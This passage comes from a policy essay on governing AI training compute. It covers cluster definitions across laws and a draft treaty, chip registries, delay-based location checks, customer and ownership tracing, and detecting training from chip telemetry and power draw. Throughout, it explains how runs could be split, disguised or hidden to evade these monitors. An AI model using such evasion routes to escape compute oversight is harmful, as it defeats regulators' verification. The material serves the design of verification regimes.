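The last condition has no minimum speed. Google's regional links would be too slow to meet the bandwidth condition, but the four regions would still form one cluster because they train together. Many home computers that exchange updates once an hour would also form one cluster. This is the only cluster definition among the four rules that fits low-communication training, but an inspector can apply it only after finding out that the machines work together.

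Rahman estimates that a developer could exceed the draft's 10²⁴ limit with $1.6 million of hardware, spread across sites that each stay within the 16-H100 limit. Exceeding the EU threshold this way would take $31 million of hardware, and exceeding California's would take $3.8 billion. Under the draft's third condition, such sites form a single covered cluster, so a developer who left them unregistered would be breaking the rule and relying on inspectors not to notice. The draft also forbids governments to "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to escape registration.

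The limit of 16 also reflects how long a small group of chips would take to complete a large training run. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, under optimistic assumptions, would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Few private individuals own that many chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. Two such groups working together efficiently would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a year, so the definition has to cover groups that cooperate.

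Rahman proposed adding a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, so that a cluster would need registration if it exceeded either the speed limit or the memory limit. A site with a lot of memory for its speed can train a larger model than a speed limit alone would suggest. Rahman estimates that the change would raise the cost of secretly reaching 10²⁵ FLOP by about half, but it would still be possible. The current treaty draft includes the memory limit, while *Article II*, a companion version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still limits only speed.

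The draft leaves other gaps for distributed runs. Each government's register must list the location, type, number and connections of its chips, with serial numbers where available. It need not list their owner or user. For permitted runs above 10²² FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors must give written approval while "physically present at the training facility". A run across nine sites has no single training facility, and the draft has no rule for choosing one or for sending inspectors to all nine.

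### Three runs under every definition

Suppose three training runs each use 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which exceeds every FLOP threshold, so only their attribution is in doubt. One firm trains the first model at three of its own sites. Five universities with no common owner share the second run equally. In the third, thousands of people earn digital tokens by lending their chips to a network. Their machines install software updates automatically, and one programmer holds the key that authorises the updates.

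| Run | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Proposed US cluster rule | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, three sites | The firm, once it places the model on the market | The firm | Three clusters, or one if the links are fast enough | One cluster; run banned |
| Five universities | Usually the coordinator, otherwise the consortium | No clear answer | Normally five clusters, each covered only if fast enough | One cluster; run banned |
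| Token network | No clear answer | No clear answer | No cluster, because home connections are too slow | One cluster; run banned |

The firm becomes harder to identify if it puts each site in a separate subsidiary. Each subsidiary then performs about 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below California's threshold. A court could reasonably find that the parent initiated the training and used all the computing power through its subsidiaries, but SB 53's affiliate rule does not settle this, because it combines only revenue, not compute. The EU total stays the same however many subsidiaries there are. If the firm hid its ownership of them, the Commission could still establish that the model passed the threshold, but it would have to determine whom to hold responsible.

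Under the EU's rules, who counts as the provider of the universities' model depends on who coordinates the project. A university that manages the project and publishes the model is probably the provider, but if the universities rotate the chair every month and publish jointly, the consortium may be. If the release is free and academic, it is also unclear whether the universities supplied the model in the course of a commercial activity.

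Under SB 53, each of the five universities has used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of its own computing power. The act's definition of a developer could cover none of them, all five because each helped to train the model, or only the one that initiated the run. None of them controls another, so they are not affiliates and California could not combine their revenues.

The token network is the hardest case for rules about legal persons. The programmer effectively controls what the machines compute, but the EU definition of a provider concerns who develops the model and places it on the market. If the finished weights appear online under the network's name, the programmer may have done neither in the ordinary sense. The Commission might treat the programmer as the coordinator, or the network as an "other body". If it chose the network, it would still need to find somebody who could carry out the provider's duties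 and pay a fine.

SB 53 is similarly unclear. The programmer may have initiated the training, but it is uncertain whether someone "uses" computing power that strangers supply. The affiliate rule does not help, because it concerns control over persons. An automatic update gives the programmer control over the contributors' machines but not over the contributors, who remain free to disconnect them.

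The treaty draft avoids this problem at first, because the machines form one covered cluster whoever controls them. It requires each government to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from conducting a banned run. But if the machines are in forty countries, a government acting alone can disconnect only those on its own territory, and the rest may keep running. The government with power over the programmer could perhaps stop the whole run with one software update. The draft does not define "conduct", so it is unclear whether that government would have to act if the programmer lived on its territory but all the chips were elsewhere.

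## Tracing who owns, rents and pays for the chips

A government that wanted to stop one of those three runs, or fine whoever was responsible, would probably start with commercial records. Advanced AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, few companies make them, and most transfers produce an invoice. These records can identify the companies involved in a training run, but they reveal much less about who directs it.

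### From the factory to the user

Take a chip that an American company designs, a factory in Taiwan makes and a small cloud company in Malaysia buys. It could leave seven sets of records:

| Step | Typical record | What it may fail to show |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | The factory's file on the chip's designer | The eventual buyer |
| First sale | Invoice, export licence or report | Someone for whom the buyer is acting |
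| Resale | Second invoice, customs papers | An undeclared sale |
| Installation | Delivery note, inventory of serial numbers | Who uses the chip |
| Hosting contract | Lease of space and electricity | Customers to whom the leaseholder rents computing time |
| Cloud account | Customer's name, hardware and hours | Who directs the customer |
| Payment | Bill and bank transfer | Where the payer got the money |

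American export rules already require some of this paperwork. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out checks for the factories that make advanced chips and the companies that package and test them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a newer rule that requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports that list the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, the product and the quantity. The reports need not include serial numbers, so an investigator could not trace an individual chip with them alone.

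Chips are easiest to lose track of when they are resold. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald explains that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor that imports chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000. The record of the first sale would still correctly name the buyer, but that company would no longer exist.

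### Owner, operator, tenant and financier

Four parties can stand behind the same chip, and each has different powers over a training run:

| Party | Role | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Has legal title to the chip | Whether to sell, move or lease it |
| Operator | Runs the machines and the building | Whether to cut off power, network or access |
| Tenant | Rents computing time | Which code and data to use, when to stop, what to do with the weights |
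| Financier | Lends or invests the money | Whether to keep paying, and on what conditions |

The tenant normally holds most of the six powers that make up control of a run. An operator can end the run by closing the tenant's account. Heim, Fist and colleagues rate this as highly feasible in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud companies could help enforce AI rules, but they note that operators usually cannot inspect a customer's code or data. An owner who has leased out the chips may have to wait until the lease ends. Lenders can attach conditions to their money. In *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm Katten advises them to include export compliance among the terms whose breach triggers a default. Such a clause could give a bank some influence over who uses the chips, but little over what a model learns.

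One company can fill all four roles, as Google could in a run across its own data centres. Macrocosmos rented the chips for the Orion-100B run from several providers, so ownership records would have led to those providers, while account records would have led to Macrocosmos.

The programmer who controls the token network's run through a signing key might not appear in any of these records, because they don't have to own, rent or pay for any of the contributors' chips. Commercial tracing works best when the controller has to buy or rent the hardware.

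### A register of chips

A chip registry would replace this scattered paperwork with one continuous record. The manufacturer would enter each chip when it left the factory, and every later holder would report receiving, transferring or scrapping it. Rahman credits the idea to Fist and Grunewald, who proposed it in 2023 to support export controls, and considers it especially effective against distributed training. Distributed runs need more chips for the same result, so it is harder to gather enough unregistered chips for one.

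The register's main check is to subtract the chips that holders account for from the number that manufacturers report. If manufacturers report 100,000 H100s, and holders account for 97,000 in use and 1,000 scrapped, then 2,000 are missing. That is only 2% of the total, but 2,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about five months. The register could therefore rule out a secret run of that size only if its errors were very small.

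Tracking would have to start with a count of the chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because distributed training lets many sites act as one. Inspections could start immediately but require access to the buildings, which governments may refuse.

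A registry shows who is responsible for a chip, but it would show who uses the chip only if the holder also had to report its tenants.

### Measuring distance by delay

Delay-based location verification checks whether a chip is where its registered holder says it is. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the time taken limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light:

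$$d \le \frac{c\,(t-t_{\text{chip}})}{2}$$

Here d is the distance, c is the speed of light (299,792 kilometres per second), t is the time between question and answer, and t_chip is the shortest time the chip needs to sign. Dividing by two accounts for the round trip. A cautious examiner can set t_chip to zero, which enlarges the possible area but never wrongly excludes a location.

If a server in Singapore receives the answer after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 299,792 × 0.004 / 2 ≈ 600 kilometres away. That range includes much of Malaysia and part of Indonesia but excludes the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, because a signal would need at least 13 milliseconds for the round trip. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, so the real distance is probably below 400 kilometres, but that limit could be too low if part of the route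 used radio.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow reply can also come from a nearby chip on a congested line. If congestion delayed the reply from a chip in Kuala Lumpur to 20 milliseconds, the test would show only that the chip was within 3,000 kilometres of the server, which would not rule out China. Examiners can narrow the area by repeating the measurement and using the fastest reply, or by adding servers in other places, since the chip must lie within the calculated distance of each one.

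Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could defeat the test by faking the chip's location, for instance by answering from an ordinary computer near the server. They think existing chips probably need better protection against tampering. Rahman is more optimistic about widespread use, because if most chips had to report their location, the authorities would notice when a large group suddenly stopped reporting.

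A version of the method is already in commercial use. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software covers more than 100,000 chips and checks their location through server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). It can cryptographically confirm the identity of Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, but not of the generation that includes the H100 (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). Nvidia has not said when the requirement will take effect or exactly how auditors will verify locations.

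### What applies in December 2026

Congress is close to requiring some form of chip tracking. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* reports that the Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the version now before Congress would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed such a bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

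| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-access rule | Requires suppliers to find out who stands behind large customers of foreign data centres | In force since 19 November |
| Nvidia's software requirement | Checks the identity and location of chips at foreign neoclouds | Company policy, without a published deadline |
| Chip Security Act | Requires tracking or inventory monitoring of exported chips | In the agreed defence package, not yet law |
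| Remote Access Security Act | Lets the Commerce Department license remote use of chips | Through the House, not yet law |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting fines | Through the Senate in May, not yet law |
| International chip registry | Records every holder of every advanced chip | Proposal |

Kasanmascheff (2026) describes the Remote Access Security Act in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, and *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* gives the size of the rewards.

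The remote-access rule is the measure in the table most relevant to distributed training. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another restricted country. The threshold is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

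The rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which Katten explains as sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. It also covers a customer outside the restricted countries who trains a model for a company inside them. A tenant could still rent 500 H100s from each of three unrelated providers and synchronise them itself, and it is unclear whether the three sites would count as linked.

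### Know your customer

A know-your-customer check is supposed to identify a customer and the person or organisation behind it. Heim and colleagues found that cloud companies already collect most of the information needed for these checks, for purposes such as billing, fraud prevention and maintenance, but that its reliability varies. Customers can fake many personal details, such as a billing address or login location, but they can hardly alter the provider's record of which chips they rented and for how long. A provider may therefore know precisely how much computation a customer bought but be wrong about who the customer is.

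Banks deal with a similar problem through "enhanced due diligence", which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a client's owners. Heim and colleagues suggest the same for customers who rent enough hardware to train a frontier model. These customers are few, so thorough checks would be affordable. They also argue that a company that trains on its own chips should not escape the rules by calling the training internal use.

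Egan and Heim proposed a know-your-customer scheme for AI in 2023. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarises it, providers would count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at code or data. If the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP, a training run would reach it after about 7 million H100-hours at 40% of top speed, so a warning at half the threshold would come at 3.5 million. A customer who split the run equally among twenty providers would use only 350,000 hours at each and never trigger that warning. Detecting the run would require combining counts from different providers, and therefore knowing which accounts belong to the same customer.

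The remote-access rule now puts pressure on foreign data centres to make such checks. Suppliers must obtain records of how a data centre vets its customers, including their direct and indirect owners. If the data centre refuses, the supplier must resolve the doubt before going ahead. For companies with mixed clients, Katten recommends adding up the computing power of each "customer group" across linked sites. Buyers in China face a similar condition under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), which grants export licences for certain chips only if the recipient screens its own remote users.

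### Following ownership upwards

To find a company's beneficial owner, an investigator lists its shareholders, then the shareholders of any companies among them, and continues until only people remain. Multiplying the percentages along the way gives the wrong answer about control. Suppose company A holds 60% of B, and B holds 60% of C, which rents the chips. A's economic share of C is

$$0.60 \times 0.60 = 0.36$$

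or 36%. If every share has one vote and a majority decides, A nevertheless controls C. It can appoint B's directors, who then cast B's 60% of the votes in C. With four links of 51% each, the company at the top would have less than 7% of the economic interest and still be in charge. A database that flagged only economic shares above half would miss both chains.

Two American rules avoid this mistake by testing each link separately. The Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control, treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned parties together own at least 50% of it. The Commerce Department modelled its Affiliates Rule on this approach. The rule extends export restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List, a blacklist, or by other companies the rule already covers. If A were on the list, the rule would cover B, and then C because B holds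 60% of it.

The Treasury's rule is in force, but the Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule is suspended. The department published the rule in September 2025 and six weeks later suspended it for a year (Federal Register, 2025). In November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, in line with the trade truce between the United States and China. The extension does not repeal the rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

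Both rules measure ownership rather than control. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the Affiliates Rule adds separate stakes together but does not automatically cover a company that a blacklisted firm controls through board seats or management rights. Applied to C, the rule would give these results:

| Ownership of C | Does a blacklisted firm control C? | Would the Affiliates Rule cover C? |
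|---|---|---|
| Blacklisted A holds 60% of B, which holds 60% of C | Yes | Yes |
| Blacklisted A holds 49% of C and appoints most of its directors | Yes | No |
| Two blacklisted firms that act independently hold 30% and 20% of C | Not through their shares alone | Yes |

A 50% rule is useful because a bank or exporter can apply it using a list of shareholders. To find out who runs a training project, investigators also need details of voting agreements, loans and appointment rights, which the list leaves out. The remote-access rule goes further than the Affiliates Rule because its customer checks cover control as well as ownership.

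### Megaspeed and its affiliates

The records of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, show how much such a search can reveal. Singapore police and American authorities are investigating whether it helped Chinese companies get around export controls. International Business Times Australia's *Megaspeed International* reports that the allegations are unproven and that no charges against Megaspeed are public. The company denies wrongdoing.

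Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) reported from company filings that another Singapore company, Swiftdata, owns all of Megaspeed. The same two people are the only listed officers of both companies, and Swiftdata shares an address with one of them, the company secretary. A shared secretary or address would be weak evidence alone, because firms that handle company paperwork serve many clients, but here the filings list Swiftdata as the owner. Finding the beneficial owner would require repeating the search on Swiftdata and any company above it.

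Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia* reported that the Malaysian trade ministry had identified Speedmatrix as a Megaspeed subsidiary that rents space in data centres in Malaysia. Speedmatrix could import AI chips without a permit, but since July 2025 it would have needed one to send them abroad. The ministry never issued one and is checking with customs officers whether any chips left the country. The owner of the data centre, the company renting space in it, the parent company in Singapore and the user of the computing power may all be different parties.

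Establishing who paid is harder. Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, but Khaleej Times found that its cash-flow statement showed less than $1 million going into investments in 2024. Leasing equipment, buying it on credit or using customers' advance payments could explain the gap, and an investigator would want to know which applies. Business Today's *Alibaba funding, Singapore base, $4 billion Nvidia chips* reports that corporate records show funding from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, but do not show the amount, Alibaba's stake or whether it has any say in Megaspeed's operations. The records therefore do not show that Alibaba controls Megaspeed.

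Investigators have to determine whether someone moved the chips to China or whether Chinese companies rented them over the internet while they stayed in Malaysia. A location check could reveal a move, but rented chips would pass it, and only the customer records would show who used them. Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* quotes a lecturer who makes a similar point about Megaspeed's rental business.

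Even the number of chips is uncertain. CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* reports that Megaspeed and Speedmatrix bought $4.8 billion of Nvidia equipment in three years, and that American investigators allege access to 240,000 restricted chips. Rahman assumes that an H100 costs $25,000. At that price, $4.8 billion would buy 192,000 chips, or about 117,000 if the money also had to cover their servers. The alleged number may be higher because the two companies bought cheaper chips, or because it includes purchases by other companies.

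### Common owners and common runs

Estimates of who owns the world's AI computing power have the same uncertainty for every large buyer, and they also depend on what counts as ownership. Heim and colleagues listed Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Oracle, Apple, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance as the most notable hyperscalers in 2024. OpenAI got its computing power mainly through Microsoft, and Anthropic through Amazon and Google. The chips Anthropic rented would count towards Amazon and Google in a ranking by owner, but towards Anthropic in a ranking by tenant. Neither ranking would show how many training runs took place on them.

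Site ownership is weak evidence of whether sites share a training run. A cloud company may own twenty sites and rent each to a different customer, with no connection between their models, and sites with separate owners can work on the same run, as Orion-100B shows. Common ownership of the tenants is stronger evidence of a shared run, because a parent company could order its subsidiaries to work together. But a parent can also let two subsidiaries develop competing models, or have one train a model while the other serves customers.

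Ownership and rental records can sometimes rule out a large training run. Suppose one parent controls five companies, and each rents 150 H100s for 60 days. At top speed, the 750 chips could perform at most 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 7.7 × 10²⁴ with less precise 8-bit arithmetic. If the companies had no other chips, they could not have exceeded the EU's threshold in those 60 days, even by working together. To find out whether they trained one model or five, an investigator would have to compare what the chips were doing and when.

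## Detecting whether a site is training a model

To work out whether several companies' chips trained one model, investigators first need to know which of those chips were training. A data centre may be training a model, running a finished one to answer users' requests (inference) or doing something unrelated, such as simulating the weather. Its purchase records and rental bills could look the same in all three cases. Workload classification means inferring from measurements which kind of work the chips are doing. It matters more when a training run is split among cloud companies (compute structuring). *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points out that the companies can detect such a run only if each can recognise training on its own machines.

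### Why training leaves a trace

Training and inference both pass text through the model in the forward pass. Training adds the backward pass, which calculates the gradient and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and the optimiser update, which changes the weights. Training therefore takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text. The rule of thumb for the size of a run has a factor of six because each token takes about two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

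Rahman and Tajdari regard the extra energy used in training as unavoidable, because a model cannot learn without the backward pass. But an electricity meter does not measure how many tokens a site processes, so a site that answers three times as many requests could use as much energy as one that trains. A snapshot of the chips' activity is not enough either, because 101 of the 286 non-training workloads that Rahman and Tajdari tried had a ratio of calculation to memory traffic within the range typical of training. Detection therefore has to rely on how the chips' activity changes over time.

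The most obvious sign of training at a large site is a regular rise and fall in power use. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases in each training step. Every chip calculates on its own data in one phase, and all the chips communicate to synchronise in the other, which needs much less power. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H100's power falls by about 80% almost instantly when communication begins. The power use of a run on 50,000 chips might drop from 35 megawatts to 7 and climb back every few seconds.

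The swings are so large because the chips wait for one another. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that the power draw of thousands of chips rises and falls together instead of averaging out. If 10,000 chips each vary by 500 watts in step, the total varies by 5 megawatts. If they vary independently, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically varies by only √10,000 × 500 watts, or 50 kilowatts. Inference is usually closer to the second case, because requests arrive irregularly and machines serving different users don't have to wait for one another.

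### Readings from the chip

Data centre operators were classifying workloads before anyone proposed it for AI regulation, mainly to use their machines more efficiently. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, collected 3,430 labelled jobs from a university supercomputer. Their best program identified which of 26 kinds of neural network a job was using with 93% accuracy from one minute of chip readings, though nobody in the experiment was trying to hide anything.

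Rahman and Tajdari tested whether training can be detected even when someone tries to disguise it. Every second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and the flow of data in and out. Their 1,404 runs covered nine types of chip, from a laptop's to the B200, a recent data centre model. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. In 421 of the training runs, the researchers tried to disguise what the chip was doing.

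The researchers then built a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many simple decision trees. It correctly classified 98.2% of runs that were not in the data used to build it. It missed about 1% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. This second figure, the false-alarm rate, matters more than overall accuracy if most of the monitored chips are not training. The program also identified undisguised training on types of chip absent from the data used to build it, with more than 99% accuracy on each, so inspectors might not need to recalibrate it for every new product.

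Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new disguises and retrained the program to recognise them. It detected every disguise it had been trained on. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they withheld each of 20 families of disguise from its training in turn. Detection averaged 95.2%, or 92.2% including disguises designed with knowledge of the program's inner workings. Detection of these ranged from 43% to 87%. An inspectorate would therefore have to keep its program secret and update it often.

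Detection was better for runs on several chips, never falling below 99.6% even for unfamiliar disguises. This is encouraging because large models need many chips. However, the largest machine tested had eight chips, all in one node, while a frontier run uses tens of thousands.

These figures assume that the readings are genuine. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, warn that whoever fully controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a chip's counters. The method therefore suits a cloud company checking its customers, who normally lack such control. If the company itself is the suspect, the chips would have to protect and sign their readings, and Rahman and Tajdari leave the design of such hardware as the next problem. Monfared and colleagues tested an alternative that does not rely on the counters, in which an inspector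 sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer. A slower answer gives some indication of how busy the chip is, but not of what it is doing.

### A probe on the power cables

An inspector who trusts neither the chip nor its operator can instead measure the electricity the chip draws. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and recorded changes in the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work, covering 25 non-AI tasks and 17 openly available language models, each doing inference and three kinds of training. Their program sorted recordings of unfamiliar models into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy.

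The optimiser update was the most recognisable part of training. During this stage the chip mainly moves data in and out of memory, so the current dips briefly and fluctuates differently. The useful part of the signal is slow by the standards of electronics. Accuracy was almost 95% even with about 38,000 measurements a second, so a cheaper instrument might be good enough.

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. When the program had not been trained on a disguise, it still detected at least 99% of the training under three of them and 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that checked for the optimiser update's dip raised the fourth figure to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp had set this rule to cause no false alarms on their original recordings, so its reliability elsewhere is less certain. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, and a run slowed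 by 69% takes more than three times as long on the same chips.

The main weakness of Gargiulo and Kulp's result is that all their recordings came from one chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested two of their published programs on new recordings from an H200. One caught all three hidden training runs, but also classified every recording of a model reading users' prompts as training. The other wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the prompt reading, but missed one of the hidden runs completely. This suggests that 97% accuracy in one laboratory may not carry over to a commercial data centre, though it does not refute the original result, because Kimpson used a much smaller model and different recording equipment.

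Kimpson's own method looks for any work that the operator has not declared. Inspectors first record the chip's current while it does declared work, and a program then flags anything that looks different. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the chip was idle for most of those hours and generated text for only about half an hour, so the false-alarm rate in a busy data centre is still very uncertain.

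An alarm from this system means only that the work was undeclared, since calculations unrelated to AI also set it off. The system also depends on the reference recording. If the recording omits a permitted task, the monitor may sound an alarm whenever that task runs, which reveals the mistake. Some other errors in the reference make the monitor miss training with no sign that anything is wrong. Inspectors can look for such errors by running some training themselves and checking whether the monitor flags it. This check exposed one faulty configuration, in which the monitor flagged only 0.17% of known training, but another faulty configuration passed the check and still missed hidden training.

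### A meter for the whole building

Fitting a probe to every chip would be a huge job. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether one meter on a data centre's electricity supply could detect training instead. The researchers had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated one with a model developed to study the electricity grid in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025). In the simulation, power rises and falls about once a second, and calculation fills 55% to 80% of each cycle. The main training run accounts for 90% of the AI load and runs alongside eight smaller jobs. For comparison, the researchers replaced the main run with inference.

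A real run does not keep perfect time, because an overheated chip or congested cable can slow every step for minutes or hours. A search for one fixed frequency would lose track of it. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar. They cut each five-minute recording into short overlapping frames, measured the strength of each frequency in every frame, and looked for a strong signal whose frequency changed slowly. The score is

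$$V=\frac{1}{n}\max_{\text{paths}}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{n}L_j(k_j)-\sum_{j=2}^{n}|k_j-k_{j-1}|\right]$$

where n is the number of frames, k_j is the frequency chosen in frame j, counted in steps of 1/16 of a cycle per second, and L_j(k_j) is the natural logarithm of its power relative to the frame's median. Each step up or down costs one point, so random peaks at scattered frequencies score badly. If a path has strengths of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.9 in three frames and moves by one step, its score is (5.7 − 1) / 3, or about 1.57. In the simulated five-minute recordings, a threshold of about 0.91 gave a false-alarm rate of 1%.

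At that rate, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised runs, even when their rhythm wandered a lot. A simpler search for a fixed frequency caught 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% once the rhythm wandered moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the system still caught 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. The disguise did not slow the chips, but the model learned less from the same amount of computation. In an experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, the model needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality. With a less effective disguise, it needed 267% more. These increases could be quite different for a frontier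 model, which is far larger.

The 96% also calls for caution because the method searched only for cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, and training can produce slower ones. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a range of 1 to 10 seconds for training steps on H100s, and in a published power trace that Jensen and colleagues used, the largest dips came about 22 seconds apart. Searching for slower cycles would require longer frames, and nobody has yet reported how well that works.

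Equipment that protects the grid can also weaken the signal. NVIDIA builds power smoothing into some of its newer systems, and the battery system that Jensen and colleagues built spreads a sudden drop over tens of seconds. Operators have good reason to install such equipment even if they have nothing to hide. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a meter between the battery and the chips, where the signal is still present.

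Finally, activity other than training can also have a regular rhythm. In a separate simulation, regular bursts of inference requests and the cycling of a power controller each looked like training in at least 97% of cases. An inspector would need a record of each building's normal rhythms before treating an alarm as suspicious.

### Trust, speed and evidence

The methods that require the least trust in the operator have the weakest evidence behind them:

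| Study | What it measures | Readings per second | Evidence | Whom or what inspectors must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings from the chip | 1 | 1,404 real runs on nine chip types | The operator, or tamper-proof chips |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in one chip's power cables | 10 million | 1,610 real recordings from one chip | Neither chip nor operator |
| Kimpson | Current in one chip's power cables | About 200,000 | 23.4 hours from one chip | The recording of declared work |
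| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of the whole facility | At least 2 | Simulation | Neither chip nor operator, once the alarm threshold is set |

The accuracy figures can't be used to rank the methods, because each study used different workloads and disguises. The methods in the last two rows also require some initial trust in the operator. To set the alarm threshold for a real building, inspectors would probably need recordings from a period when they knew no large training run was under way, but the operator decides what runs there. So they might have to supervise the site closely for a few days before they could rely on a meter alone.

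Combining methods would make training harder to disguise. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's own power reading with a meter at the wall socket. The rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts during some of the disguised runs. The chip's readings did not include this power.

Operators may object that the measurements reveal trade secrets. Rahman and Tajdari describe their method as preserving privacy because it doesn't access the model's weights or training data. However, Tang and colleagues identified the type of network from similar readings, so inspectors might still learn something about a company's designs. An agreement could limit this by requiring the equipment to report only whether the site is training a model and to delete the measurements.

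### Whose run, and how large?

None of these tests identifies who controls the compute. The meter's location points to the building's operator, and customer records may then lead to the tenant, so investigators would need both the physical measurements and the commercial records.

The tests do not establish the size of a run either, although most rules depend on it. Total energy use is an unreliable guide to size because the energy needed for one operation varies with the type of arithmetic and the data. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this variation on A100 chips. They found that, in the worst case, a power trace could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because they expressed capacity in the declared type of arithmetic, and chips perform some other types faster.

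With the strictest additional checks, including repeating the declared work under observation, the limit fell to 5.9%. If the same percentage applied to 1,000 H100s over 30 days, inspectors could not rule out a hidden run of about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 15 times the level at which the draft treaty on superintelligence would require supervision (10²² FLOP).

### When only the links between sites are slow

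The facility meter depends on chips that work in step. Low-communication distributed training makes replicas synchronise less often, but it probably would not defeat the method at large sites.

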